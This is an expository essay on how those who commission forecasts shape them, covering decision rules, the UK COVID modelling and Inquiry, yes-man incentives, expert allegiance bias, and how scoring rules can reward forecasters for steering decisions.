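# How those who commission forecasts shape how the forecasts are read and used

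## What forecasts are commissioned for, and when ignoring one is reasonable

A forecast is a statement about what will happen or how likely something is to happen. Governments, central banks, firms and courts commission many forecasts, usually from somebody else, such as a consultancy, a team of economists, a weather service, a statistical model or, lately, an AI system. The principal, or client, is the person or body that commissions a forecast and has the power to act on it, and the forecaster is the person, team or system that produces it. Intelligence agencies call their forecasts estimates, but the relationship is the same. Because the principal decides what to do next, the principal also ultimately decides what the forecast means.

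Suppose a city council is considering a new rail line and hires a consultancy to forecast ridership. The council first has to ask a question, and the wording matters because "How many people will ride on a weekday in year ten, if trains come every ten minutes and a ticket costs $3?" is a different question from "Will the line succeed?" The consultants answer using census figures, traffic counts and a model of how people travel. Councillors read the report, or more likely its summary, and weigh it against whatever else they have, such as the transport department's own guess or a more pessimistic study from a bus company. They may override the forecast by replacing it, altering it, or basing the decision on a different one. Then they build the line, drop it, or build something smaller.

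Suppose the consultants expect 30,000 weekday riders but give a 20% chance of fewer than 12,000, a level at which the city would have to cut its buses to keep the trains running. A forecast that includes a likelihood like this is a probability forecast, and a single outcome can hardly refute it. Even if only 9,000 people ride, the 20% estimate may have been sound. The council can instead check the consultants' calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If they gave fifty lines a 20% chance of failure, about ten should have failed. Good calibration doesn't by itself make a forecast useful. A firm that knew only that a fifth of all rail lines fail could say 20% every time and be perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts wouldn't help the council choose between lines.

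### The forecast and the decision

The 20% is a forecast of how likely the line is to fail. Whether to build it also depends on costs and on what the council cares about. Suppose a successful line is worth $500 million to the city after costs, and a failed one loses $1 billion. The average gain from building is then 0.8 × 500 − 0.2 × 1,000 = $200 million, so a council that fully believes the forecast can reasonably go ahead. Now suppose the smaller city next door gets the same forecast for a similar line. There a $1 billion loss would mean default, closed clinics and years of higher taxes, which the council considers as bad as losing $3 billion. The same calculation now gives 0.8 × 500 − 0.2 × 3,000 = −$200 million, so this council can reasonably refuse, even though it also believes the forecast.

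If success brings a gain G and failure a loss L, building and not building have the same average outcome when the chance of failure is G / (G + L). That is 33% for the larger city and about 14% for the smaller one, and the forecast of 20% falls between them. A method like this for turning forecasts into a choice is called a decision rule. A council might reasonably use a different rule, such as refusing any project that could bankrupt it, however good the average outcome.

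Conversely, people's values can lead them to attempt something that is unlikely to succeed. In a podcast interview, McBrien, Véliz and Patja (2026), *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz*, the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz gives the example of British legal insurers, who pay for a case only if they see at least a 51% chance of winning. Véliz grants that the rule makes financial sense but worries about its effect on justice, since a wrongdoer need only make a lawsuit slightly unlikely to succeed for the insurer not to fund it. A claimant can fully accept an insurer's forecast of a 1% chance and still sue because it is the right thing to do.

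The council's choice also affects the outcome being forecast. *In Defense of the Hedgehogs* (Cato Unbound, 2011), by the economist John Cochrane, distinguishes forecasts that read the signs from conditional forecasts, which answer questions of the form "if we do this, what follows?" The slope of the yield curve (the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates) is a good sign of a coming recession, but a government would not avert the recession by altering the slope. A ridership forecast is conditional, so if the council runs trains every twenty minutes when the consultants assumed every ten, empty carriages are little evidence that the consultants forecast badly.

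Sometimes the exact number in a forecast hardly matters. Millner and Heyen (2017) ask how much accurate long-range prediction is worth to a rational decision-maker, and whether short-range forecasts can replace it when the decision-maker can adjust to new information. The rail line illustrates this. Suppose the larger city can build half the line first and stop there if few people come. This caps the loss at $300 million, but the delay reduces the gain to $450 million. The break-even chance of failure then rises to 60%. The council would now start building whether the consultants put the chance of failure at 10%, 20% or 40%, so it doesn't need to settle which figure is right.

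### Good grounds for setting a forecast aside

A difference in values doesn't change the forecast, only the decision that follows from it. A principal can also have grounds to doubt the number itself, such as knowing something the forecaster doesn't. Suppose the consultants saw a 40% chance that the regional hospital would not move to a site beside the smaller city's line. They put the risk of failure at 35% without the hospital and 10% with it, and the weighted average is their 20% forecast. The mayor has a signed agreement with the hospital that is still confidential. Given the agreement, the mayor can put the risk at 10%, which is below the 14% break-even, so building is reasonable.

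The forecaster may also have a poor record. If 16 of the last 40 lines the firm gave a 20% chance of failure did fail, that is too many to blame on bad luck, and a council does better to read the firm's 20% as 40%. At 40%, even the larger city should hold off.

American transit agencies earned this kind of distrust. *Scaling the Summit*, in Transfers Magazine, reports that an early comparison of all ten federally funded rail projects then running found that forecast ridership exceeded actual ridership by 65% on average. One transit professional recalled "some really horrendous misses" and a reputation that New Starts, the federal program that funds such lines, has struggled to overcome. However, *What Is a Forecast for?* (Voulgaris, 2020) reports that New Starts forecasts have become more accurate over time, so a reader who still applied the old discount in full would be overcorrecting.

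When a forecaster has no track record, the principal has to rely on less conclusive questions. *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (Véliz, 2026) suggests asking who gains if people believe the prediction, and whether the figure comes from data or was made up. These are fair questions, but a forecaster's interest in the answer is evidence about the forecaster, not about how many people will take the train. It is a reason to examine the forecast more closely or to buy a second one.

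Some people set aside forecasts they have no quarrel with. In fieldwork in Belize, Kenya and the United Kingdom, described in the Society for Cultural Anthropology's *Encountering the Climate Regime*, many managers in water and farming told researchers that they did not use probability forecasts more than a few days ahead. Acting on such forecasts would pay over many seasons, by the same kind of arithmetic as the council's. But a manager may not survive one decision that looks wrong in hindsight, and some people had no means of acting on a warning anyway. The UK Met Office itself tells emergency planners not to commit resources on the strength of its three-month outlooks. A farmer who can't afford to respond is plainly being reasonable. The water manager's case is less comfortable: caution that protects the manager's job may well cost the people who drink the water. (On further questioning,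 managers often said that they did look at the forecasts, as one piece of context among others, so "ignoring" may be too strong a word for what they do.)

All of these grounds are easy to fake. A mayor who wants the line can always have a feeling about the hospital, or recall that consultants tend to be pessimistic. A good reason differs from wishful thinking mostly in that somebody else can check it. Values change the break-even point but not the probability, so a mayor who argues that the risk can't be as high as 20% because the line matters too much to the town is thinking wishfully. Private information must be a particular fact that the forecaster lacked. If the consultants already knew about the hospital, the mayor is counting it twice. A poor record is a count of past forecasts, and it applies whether the new forecast is welcome or not, so a council that discounts only a firm's bad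 news isn't using its record. The safest course is to write the grounds down before the forecast arrives. Failing that, the council can ask whether it would have raised the same objection to a forecast it liked, as could a president with an unwelcome intelligence estimate. Even when principals have good reasons to override forecasts, it takes measurement to show whether they end up closer to the truth.

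### Forecasts that nobody needs to believe

So far the council has wanted to know how many people will ride. Principals often want something else from a forecast, and then they may not care much whether it is accurate.

The best-known example comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who became a US Army weather officer in 1943 and went to a research unit, according to a history excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Kenneth Arrow, weather officer* (2018). Some of his colleagues had to forecast the weather a month ahead. The group's statisticians checked these forecasts and found them no better than chance. The forecasters agreed and asked to stop. In an essay quoted in Mike Norman Economics' *Why economic forecasting is such a worthless waste of time* (2014), Arrow recalled being told that the Commanding General knew the forecasts were no good, but "he needs them for planning purposes."

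Arrow told this as a story about people's unwillingness to entertain uncertainty. A kinder reading is that the forecasts helped officers coordinate. Staff officers who must fix next month's fuel, clothing and flying hours all need to assume the same weather, and one shared number, even a bad one, may serve them better than six private guesses. But the long-run average for the month would have done that job just as well, and nobody would have mistaken it for knowledge. The kinder reading also fits poorly with how the military treated Arrow's other work. In Asheville he worked out how aircraft could use high-altitude winds to save fuel on Atlantic crossings. The calculation was sound, but the military did nothing with it at the time, while it went on ordering forecasts it knew to be worthless. Using the winds this way became standard practice after the war.

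Martha Feldman and James March, two scholars of organisations, gave a general account of such behaviour in a 1981 paper on information as signal and symbol, which Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012) summarises. Feldman and March observed that people in organisations collect information that plays no part in their choices: "They ask for reports and do not read them." Sometimes they decide before the facts they asked for arrive. One reason is that they have more information than they can process. Another is that decision-makers know many of their choices will look wrong afterwards, so they collect more than they can use in case somebody asks what they knew. In a culture that prizes rational choice, a thick file also makes the people in charge look competent and their decision look sound, even if nobody has opened it.

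Transit agencies, for example, submit rail forecasts in support of applications for federal money, so an agency typically wants the line already and needs a forecast to support it. The American Planning Association's *Ridership Forecasts Should Do More Than Go With the Flow*, an account of Voulgaris's research, notes that few ridership forecasts have influenced the decision at all. Véliz offers a historical reason why numbers suit this purpose, arguing in the Lawfare interview that officials with neither divine right nor votes behind them took up statistics to justify themselves to citizens, much as rulers had once consulted a priestess. Véliz also argues that an algorithm now lets officials say "it wasn't me."

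Feldman and March add that when people gather information to win an argument, their opponents gather more, and a decision-maker would be "curiously unwise" to treat any of it as innocent. Ignoring a forecast produced this way may be sensible, but a decision-maker who has learned to ignore forecasts will ignore the honest ones too.

### Véliz's thesis that predictions are commands

In *Prophecy* (2026), a history of prediction from the ancient oracles to machine learning, Véliz goes further and treats prediction as mainly an exercise of power. Predictions are often "power moves disguised as quests for knowledge", a line Martin Cohen quotes in his sceptical review for The Philosopher, *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026). The argument draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a speech act, an utterance that does something in the world, as when a registrar marries a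 couple. A prediction has the grammar of a description, but on Véliz's account the future contains no facts to describe, so a prediction must serve another purpose, usually to direct what people do. In *AI is the new Oracle of Delphi. That’s bad news* (2026), Véliz calls predictions "closer to commands than descriptions". On this view, "It will rain tomorrow" amounts to "take your umbrella". When a financial agency announces that a country is heading for trouble, investors leave and so bring about the trouble it predicted.

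Véliz's *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common* retells a story in which the forecaster uses this power on his client. The astrologer of King Louis XI of France correctly predicted a lady's death, which so alarmed the king that he arranged to have the man thrown from a window at his signal. First, though, Louis asked how long the astrologer himself would live. The astrologer answered that he would die three days before the king, and Louis never gave the signal. With most commissioned forecasts, the client holds the power. The council can act where the consultants can't, and if the forecast works as a command, the council has bought it to direct at somebody else, such as the taxpayers, the opposition or the ministry with the money.

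The thesis looks weakest when applied to the weather. If "60% chance of rain" is a command, it is hard to say what it commands. A wedding planner hires a tent and a farmer leaves the irrigation off, each acting on their own costs and values after hearing the same forecast. Forecasters can also be right or wrong in a way that people who give orders cannot. In an interview on The Maybe's *Beware the AI Prophets*, Véliz describes the test, using an app whose 60% forecasts come true 60% of the time, and says that even this is at best an educated guess. That concedes a good deal, because an honest council is trying to buy a guess that comes true as often as the forecaster says. Véliz also consults a weather app every day and has no objection to prediction in science, where people go on to test it. Véliz mainly objects to predictions about human beings, who hear them and react. Cohen also attacks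 the premise, arguing that it looks factual enough to say the sun will rise in the east tomorrow.

Officials also check forecasts of human behaviour, such as transit ridership, against results. *Crystal Balls and Black Boxes*, a policy brief, reports that the Federal Transit Administration now requires a comparison of forecast and actual ridership for completed projects. The agency also reduced its reliance on forecasts in choosing which lines to fund. Transfers Magazine credits that change with making forecasts more accurate, so the comparisons alone can't explain the improvement.

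A visible miss doesn't always lead to a correction either. *People make bad forecasts, then they move on* (Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, 2020) recounts how the economist Paul Samuelson's textbook showed the Soviet economy overtaking the American one. Edition after edition repeated the analysis with a later date and didn't acknowledge the earlier failures. By 1980, the overtaking was due between 2002 and 2012. Anyone could have checked that forecast against the outcome, but nobody with power over the textbook insisted on it.

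Véliz's answer to the scoring objection is that some predictions remove the evidence against them. If an algorithm marks a job applicant as a poor prospect and employers believe it, nobody learns whether the applicant would have done well. Rail forecasts have the same problem when they are too low. If a council builds a line because of a forecast that was too high, passenger counts will show the error, but if it rejects a line because of a forecast that was too low, there are no passengers to count and the error never appears in the consultants' record.

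## How the client's question and money shape the forecast

So far the council has received a finished forecast and decided what to make of it. But it could have influenced the number earlier, when it wrote the question and decided whom to pay and on what terms.

Consultants usually work from terms of reference, a document in which the client lists the questions they must answer and the assumptions they should make. If a council's terms ask for ridership on three possible rail routes, the consultants may forecast all three accurately, but the council still won't know whether a faster bus service would carry as many people for a tenth of the cost. The report won't look wrong, because it will have answered everything the council asked. Intelligence agencies also answer questions set by their clients, as when the White House asked in 2025 about the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua.

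### The scenarios that British modellers ran

In December 2021 a new COVID-19 variant, Omicron, was spreading quickly through Britain, and the government had to decide whether to impose another lockdown. Its main scientific advice came from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which relied on a subgroup called SPI-M for epidemic models. Graham Medley chaired SPI-M. On 18 December Fraser Nelson, then editor of The Spectator, questioned Medley on Twitter about the models.

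In *My Twitter conversation with the chairman of the Sage Covid modelling committee*, Nelson bases his main question on an analysis by the bank JP Morgan. The bank's analysts noticed that a study from Medley's university, the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, assumed Omicron was as deadly as the previous variant, Delta, although early evidence from South Africa suggested it was milder. When they adjusted for this, they found that COVID patients at the end of January would fill only 33% as many beds as at the peak a year earlier, which hospitals could manage without new restrictions. Nelson asked why the SAGE modellers had not presented a scenario like that. Medley replied, "We generally model what we are asked to model," and added that decision-makers were generally interested only in situations where they had to decide something.

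Modelling only the situations that would require a decision can mislead even if every model is sound. Suppose modellers think a new variant is equally likely to have any of four levels of severity, and only the two worst would overwhelm hospitals. Officials ask about situations that would require a decision, so the modellers run only the two worst and model both accurately. A minister who assumes those two are the whole range will think the country certainly needs restrictions, when the chance that it does is 50%.

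Medley disputed this when he gave evidence to MPs the following March, in the Science and Technology Committee's *UK science, research and technology capability and influence in global disease outbreaks* (2022). "We are not told what to model," he said. The academics on SPI-M could model whatever they liked, but they saw no point in modelling something that didn't interest decision-makers, so they talked to officials first. The charge that the modellers simply left out the mild case doesn't hold up. Medley said that the modelling of 13 December had included severities as low as 10% of Delta's, and the Spectator's *Does Warwick's Omicron modelling make restrictions more likely?* itself reported, after the exchange, that one of SAGE's teams had modelled a milder Omicron. Freedman, in *New approach needed to avoid Covid data disputes and modelling misunderstanding*, a comment for the Institute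 for Government, called the press reaction an "unfortunate misunderstanding", though one that Medley had done much to invite with his tweets.

Their range was still too high. On 15 December SPI-M published scenarios for roughly the measures that the government then kept, with deaths peaking at between 600 and 6,000 a day. The actual peak was about 285. Medley told the MPs that the modellers had lacked a key fact about Omicron, the short time between one infection and the next, and that people had changed their behaviour sharply in mid-December, so the error need not have come from the client's question.

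Medley also said that the worst thing for him as chair would be for the government to ask, "Why didn't you tell us it could be that bad?" Greg Clark, who chaired the committee of MPs, observed that the modellers seemed less worried about the opposite complaint, that nobody had told ministers how benign things might be. Medley agreed that interest naturally lay in the outcomes that would require decisions. An adviser in that position has a reason to stretch the range upwards even if nobody tells him to.

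The government did not lock down. In Nelson's *How Britain (narrowly) avoided lockdown last Christmas*, published a year later, Medley says of the people he briefed, "We obviously made sure that the people we were talking to did understand." If so, officials knew what kind of range they had been given. The public had only the documents and the headlines. In a joint article, Medley and other SPI-M members complained that the worst case often gets the most attention.

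### What the Covid Inquiry found about commissioning

In early 2020 the modellers' sense of what the client wanted had instead steered them away from modelling a lockdown. Hallett (2025), the chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, found in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* that the government had not given its scientific advisers clear objectives or "red lines", so they had to guess which policies were worth modelling. John Edmunds, a member of SPI-M, told the Inquiry it was not clear to him that measures as radical as a lockdown "were politically acceptable", and that the modellers therefore spent less time on them in early March than they should have. According to the Inquiry's summary, reprinted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), they did not model the implications of a lockdown until mid-March.

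Britain locked down on 23 March. In her statement accompanying *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, Hallett estimates that acting a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July. Missing models don't fully explain the delay, since ministers also failed to act on warnings. But a government is unlikely to choose an option early if its advisers haven't examined it. The modellers had narrowed their answer without being asked to, based on a wrong guess about what the client would accept.

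Explicit questions also caused problems. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the Inquiry that officials often asked for more detail than the evidence could support, and requests for very specific scenarios overwhelmed the modellers. Other groups received questions so broad or vague that they had to rewrite them, which delayed the advice. Hallett found little evidence that decision-makers in any of the UK's four nations received substantive economic modelling, so they had detailed projections of infections but very little to weigh them against.

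Commissioning improved from the summer of 2020, when officials began to sort and track requests. From that December the head of the government's COVID taskforce attended SAGE and SPI-M meetings, which gave the modellers a "better understanding of what could be conceivable policy". Hallett counts this as progress, and it surely saved work. But modellers who know which policies are conceivable will stop modelling the rest, a drawback the Inquiry doesn't dwell on. In February 2020 a national lockdown was close to inconceivable. Medley's exchange with Nelson came a year after the closer contact began.

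One protection is to let forecasters answer questions nobody has asked. Scotland's COVID advisory group, which did about 80% of its work on commission, gave the Scottish Government unrequested advice eight times. Its chair called this a strength of an independent group. The Inquiry also asks governments to explain their objectives from the start of a pandemic and to check that requests are clear, but this is not one of its 19 numbered recommendations. In its response, the UK Government (2026) concentrates on those 19 and passes the other findings to policy teams "for consideration".

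Forecasters who choose their own questions can choose the wrong ones too. In 2026 the executive director of the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, complained that forecasters give very precise answers to questions officials never asked. The director said they spend weeks settling the exact wording that determines how a question will resolve, and far less time finding out what the organisation has to decide. Senior officials often don't know which risks to look at, and want help with that before they want a probability. The complaint rests on the director's own conversations, and the director, whose job is to help institutions use forecasts, has an interest in this diagnosis. But it fits the Inquiry's evidence, in which both sides were guessing what the other needed.

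### Paying for agreement

SPI-M's members were volunteers, so money can't explain which scenarios they ran. The government now plans guidance on compensating universities whose staff give SAGE a lot of time, provided any payment protects SAGE's independence. Most forecasters, however, work for a salary or a fee, and the person paying usually judges their work long before anyone knows how the forecast turned out.

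The economist Canice Prendergast analysed this position in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993). In the model, a manager wants a subordinate to find something out but can't check his answer against the facts. She has a rough view of her own, so she rewards him according to how closely his report agrees with it. Agreement is some evidence that he did the work, because two people who look carefully at the same thing should come to similar answers.

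Suppose the council's transport director privately expects the rail line to carry 30,000 riders, and an analyst on her staff estimates 20,000 in his study. The two estimates are equally reliable and their errors are independent. The analyst gets a bigger bonus the closer his reported figure is to hers.

If the forecaster doesn't know what the director thinks, his best guess at her figure is his own estimate, because she is also trying to get ridership right. He reports 20,000. She can then average that with her own 30,000 and plan for 25,000, which makes the best use of what they both know. But if she has mentioned her 30,000 in a meeting, he earns most by reporting 30,000. The figure she has paid for is then her own, but it looks like independent confirmation, so she plans for 30,000 with more confidence than before.

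More often the analyst has only a hint of the director's figure. Suppose his study predicts 20,000 riders, he hears a rumour that she expects 30,000, and the rumour and the study are equally good guides to her figure. His best guess at her figure is then halfway between the two, so he reports 25,000. Some of that increase is legitimate, since the director's view is evidence about ridership. But the rumour is weaker evidence about ridership than about her view, because it contains her error as well as its own. If her estimate and his have independent errors, each with a variance of 1, the gap between them has a variance of 2. The rumour is an equally good guide to her figure, so its error about that figure also has a variance of 2. As a guide to ridership, it therefore has an error variance of 3, against 1 for the study, and should get a quarter of the weight. An honest analyst would report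 22,500, so the other 2,500 riders in the forecast serve only to flatter the director.

If the rumour differs from the director's figure by an error with variance v, an honest analyst gives the rumour a weight of 1/(2 + v) and an analyst paid for agreement gives it 2/(2 + v), assuming normally distributed errors and no other information. The second analyst therefore gives the rumour twice the weight it deserves, however accurate it is.

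A director who understands this will discount the report, so it won't mislead her, but she will have learned little for her money. She can't solve the problem by no longer rewarding agreement, because the analyst would then have no reason to do the study. Prendergast's main result is this trade-off, in which stronger rewards produce more effort but less honesty. She can avoid it by keeping her opinion to herself, which is difficult for anyone who runs a department. She could also pay the analyst using a scoring rule, a formula that bases the reward on the stated probability and the outcome, but ridership in year ten won't be known in time to set this year's bonus.

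### When one kind of mistake costs the forecaster more

Managers also shape forecasts by getting angrier about some errors than others. In *Rationale for choosing a less accurate forecast*, Geurts (2000) draws partly on his own time as a forecaster in manufacturing to describe a company where running out of stock was very serious but overfilling warehouses was not. Suppose the forecaster gets four times as much blame for each unit short as for each unit left over. It is then worth raising the forecast by a unit whenever the chance of running short is above 20%, so the forecaster's safest figure is one that sales have an 80% chance of staying below. A manager who reads it as the most likely figure will make too much in most years. Medley likewise feared one kind of error more than the other, that of having failed to warn ministers.

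Whether a forecast errs high or low depends on whose complaints the forecaster faces. Geurts reports that state tax forecasters tend to guess low, since a deficit brings bad headlines and a surplus lets politicians take credit. National budget forecasts, by contrast, often err towards optimism. Within a single firm, sales managers with quotas to meet want a low sales forecast, while an advertising department whose budget depends on expected sales wants a high one. Geurts adds that sometimes a boss who dislikes the forecast tells the forecaster to change it.

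Geurts offers experience and argument but no data. Galbraith and Merrill (1996), in *The politics of forecasting*, surveyed corporate forecasters about requests to revise their numbers. A survey can show that such requests happen, but it is poor evidence of the harm they do. A boss who asks for a revision may know something the forecaster doesn't, such as the mayor's confidential agreement with the hospital, and forecasters probably remember insulting requests better than useful ones.

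Geurts proposes that forecasters give managers an optimistic, a pessimistic and a most likely figure and let them choose. Forecasters then no longer have to endorse a number they don't believe. Managers can still choose the number they wanted all along, but the most likely figure stays on file.

### Influence or selection?

Forecasts differ depending on who commissions them. In the early 2000s Robert Bain and colleagues at the credit-rating agency Standard & Poor's compared predicted with actual traffic on toll roads. The forecasts were too high on average, but those that lenders had commissioned overshot by less than the rest, which included forecasts for companies bidding to build the roads. This is what one would expect if clients got the numbers they wanted, because lenders lose money when traffic falls short and bidders need high forecasts to win.

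But the comparison doesn't show that any forecaster changed a number to please a client. Lenders may hire cautious firms, and bidders may hire optimistic ones. The contract also tends to go to the bidder with the highest traffic forecast, so the forecasts for roads that get built will be too high even if every forecaster was honest and made only random errors.

Courts allow a closer comparison, because experts for both sides often assess the same person. In some American states a court can keep a sex offender confined after his sentence if he seems likely to offend again. The experts in these cases often use the PCL-R, a checklist that scores psychopathic traits from 0 to 40. Prosecution experts gave scores averaging around 24, and defence experts gave the same individuals around 18, according to Palo Alto University's *What should forensic psychologists know about PCL-R training for field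 reliability challenges*. Since both sides scored the same people, the gap could reflect differences in how the experts score. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains that real cases can't show whether working for one side changes an expert's scores, because the cases are adversarial. A prosecutor who knows which psychologists score high will hire one of them, and that psychologist can then give a sincere opinion.

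In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), the psychologists Daniel Murrie and Marcus Boccaccini and their colleagues assigned experts to sides themselves instead of letting lawyers choose them. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score offenders from case files, and deceived some into believing they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Murrie and Boccaccini explain in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (2014) that the assignment was random and that everyone scored the same four files. Any consistent difference between the groups must therefore come from what the experts believed about their client.

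On the three main cases, the supposed prosecution experts gave PCL-R scores that averaged about three points higher than those of the supposed defence experts, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. The gap was smaller on the Static-99R, an instrument for estimating the risk of reoffending that leaves less to the scorer's judgement. The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as would happen in a trial. In nearly a third of the pairs, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher.

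Some of those wide gaps would occur without bias, because experts disagree anyway. The largest effect in the experiment was 0.85 standard deviations. If that corresponds to a gap of three points, the standard deviation is about 3.5 points, and two experts with no allegiance would differ by more than six points in the prosecution's favour about 11% of the time. By this rough calculation, experts' believing they had a client more than doubled the frequency of a gap that could decide a case.

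Comparing the three-point gap in the experiment with the six-point gap in real cases does not establish that half of the courtroom gap comes from influence and half from selection. Pacific Standard describes the experimental pressure as not very strong, and these experts had no long acquaintance with a lawyer and no next case to hope for, so influence in real cases may well exceed three points. On the other hand, the cases that reach a contested hearing may be the ones on which experts differ most.

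Separate evidence suggests that selection happens, and that experts do some of it themselves. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about the death penalty. Those who opposed it more strongly were more willing to work for the defence and more likely to refuse capital cases from anyone. Stronger supporters were more willing to take capital cases whoever asked. So even a lawyer who picked at random from the willing experts would be choosing from a group skewed in their views on the death penalty. The survey measured willingness and not scores, so it doesn't show how far this skew affects what experts tell the court.

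Experts also seem poor at noticing their own allegiance. In follow-up surveys, Murrie and Boccaccini found that experts knew about the problem in general but often had a "blind spot" about themselves. Asking experts whether the client influenced their opinion is therefore unlikely to reveal much.

Later experiments have given mixed results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) randomly told 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany that they were working for the defence, for the accessory prosecution (a lawyer acting for the alleged victim) or for the court. All then judged the credibility of an allegation of child sexual abuse. Their credibility ratings did not differ significantly by client, but their use of the evidence did. Those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence that undermined the allegation.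 Among the earlier experiments on such credibility judgements, one produced allegiance by sending participants letters from the two sides, but another used the same method and found none.

The German result doesn't overturn the American one. Most participants were students, they received a voucher worth only a few euros, and the sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could easily miss a small one. More interestingly, the result suggests that a client can affect the argument without changing the number. That would matter to the council, whose members read the consultants' summary but seldom the model behind it. The researchers also had half the participants use a method from intelligence analysis, in which they set out the rival explanations in a grid and checked each piece of evidence against all of them, but this made no significant difference.

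### Feedback from a client halfway through

Some clients see a draft forecast and respond to it. Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) is a rare published account of this. John Halstead commissioned the company, which sells forecasts by people with unusually accurate records, to estimate how the pandemic began. On 8 December 2023 the forecasters together put the chance of natural spread from an animal at 73% and of a research accident at 25%. On 21 December Halstead sent them questions about their reasoning and a list of things to read. Over the next few days their figure for natural spread fell to 67%.

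A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reproduced in Scene Wiki's *Superforecasters*, asked whether clients could bias the results this way. It imagined a client who favoured the laboratory theory sending a list of arguments for it, and said the probabilities never quite recovered. According to the original report, however, the client's list had four items on each side, and by 23 February the estimate for natural spread was 74%, one point higher than at the start. Ten of the 54 forecasters still thought an accident more likely.

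That doesn't prove the client had no influence. All the forecasters received the client's feedback, and they were also reading new studies and arguing with one another throughout, so there is no way to tell how the estimate would have moved without the feedback. The dip in December could equally have been deference to a paying client or a sensible response to good arguments. Nobody can check whether 67% or 74% was closer, because there is no agreed answer about the pandemic's origin. With 54 forecasters, though, Good Judgment could have sent the client's comments to a random half and compared the two groups.

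## Why honest forecasting can stop paying when the forecast decides the action

Suppose the transport director can wait until year ten to pay her analyst's bonus, and uses a scoring rule to set it. The analyst no longer gains by echoing her opinion, but he may still gain by misleading her, for a reason unrelated to what she wants to hear.

A simple scoring rule for a yes-or-no event is

reward = 1 − (o − q)²

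where q is the probability the forecaster states, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 60% earns 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 if the event happens and 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 if it doesn't. If the forecaster believes the true probability is p, the average reward from saying q works out as

1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

The statement q appears only in the last term, which is zero when q = p, so an honest forecast earns more on average than any other. A scoring rule is proper if an honest forecast earns the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other forecast earns as much. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that the difference matters. Paying a forecaster $5 whatever happens is proper, but it gives the forecaster no reason to be accurate.

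The middle term, p(1 − p), is how much of the score even an honest forecaster loses to uncertainty. It is largest for a coin toss, where an honest forecaster scores 0.75, and zero for a certainty, where an honest forecaster scores 1. Forecasters can't change this term if their forecasts have no effect, but one whose client acts on the forecast can try to get the client to do something more predictable.

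### A forecaster who prefers the worse project

Suppose a principal can afford only one of two projects, A or B. The principal asks a forecaster for each project's chance of success, picks the one with the higher stated chance, and later scores the forecast for that project alone, since the other never happens. The forecaster knows the true chances are 60% for A and 10% for B.

If the forecaster reports both probabilities honestly, the principal picks A, and the forecaster earns 1 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.76 on average. If the forecaster reports 0% for A and 10% for B, the principal picks B, and the forecaster earns 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91 on average. The lie about A doesn't reduce the forecaster's pay, because nobody will find out how A would have done. Lying raises the forecaster's average pay by a fifth and cuts the principal's chance of success from 60% to 10%.

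The forecaster prefers B because it will almost certainly fail, which makes it easy to predict. Under this scoring rule, steering the decision to the worse project earns a better score whenever the two projects' chances of success add up to less than 100%, because the worse project's chance is then further from 50%. With chances of 90% and 40%, the better project is also the more predictable, so honesty earns the better score. The principals most exposed are therefore those choosing among projects that are unlikely to succeed, such as a research funder most of whose applicants will fail. A forecaster scored this way would do best by steering the funder's money to the applicant least likely to succeed.

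Unlike Prendergast's yes-man and the forensic experts, who leaned towards whoever was paying them, the forecaster here doesn't care which project the principal picks or hopes for, and may push the principal towards one nobody wanted. Hiring somebody independent therefore doesn't prevent the problem. Checking the forecaster's calibration doesn't reveal it either, because the record contains only the projects that went ahead, and the forecaster was honest about those.

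The argument describes an incentive and is not evidence that consultants act on it. Few consultants are paid according to a scoring rule. But Li and Libgober (2023) note in *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* that earlier research treats reputation as a main motive for forecasters. A firm that advertises its accuracy has a weaker form of the same incentive.

### Decision markets

People first noticed the problem in the economist Robin Hanson's 1999 proposal for decision markets, which use forecasts to choose an action. They build on prediction markets, where traders take turns revising a public forecast. Each trader earns the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced, and so profits only by improving the forecast. Decision markets apply this rule to conditional forecasts. The principal opens one market for each possible action, takes the action with the best final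 forecast, pays out on that market, and cancels all the trades in the others.

Chen and colleagues give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market forecasts are a 67% chance of profit for solar and 40% for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 33% chance. If the trader corrects the solar forecast honestly, the company will choose wind and cancel the solar trades. The trader will then earn nothing, because they didn't change the wind forecast. The trader does better to correct the solar forecast and also claim that wind has no chance of profit. The company then builds solar, which the trader thinks is the worse project, and under the scoring rule above the trader earns an average of 0.11 for correcting 67% to 33%.

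### What the theorems rule out

In 2010, the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm analysed the flaw under two standards of honesty. Under the stricter one, a forecaster must earn most by being honest about every possible action. Othman and Sandholm showed that no scoring rule achieves this with a single forecaster if the principal's decision rule is deterministic, meaning that the same forecasts always lead to the same action. This is because, as in the two-project example, a forecaster loses nothing by lying about an action that the principal will certainly not take.

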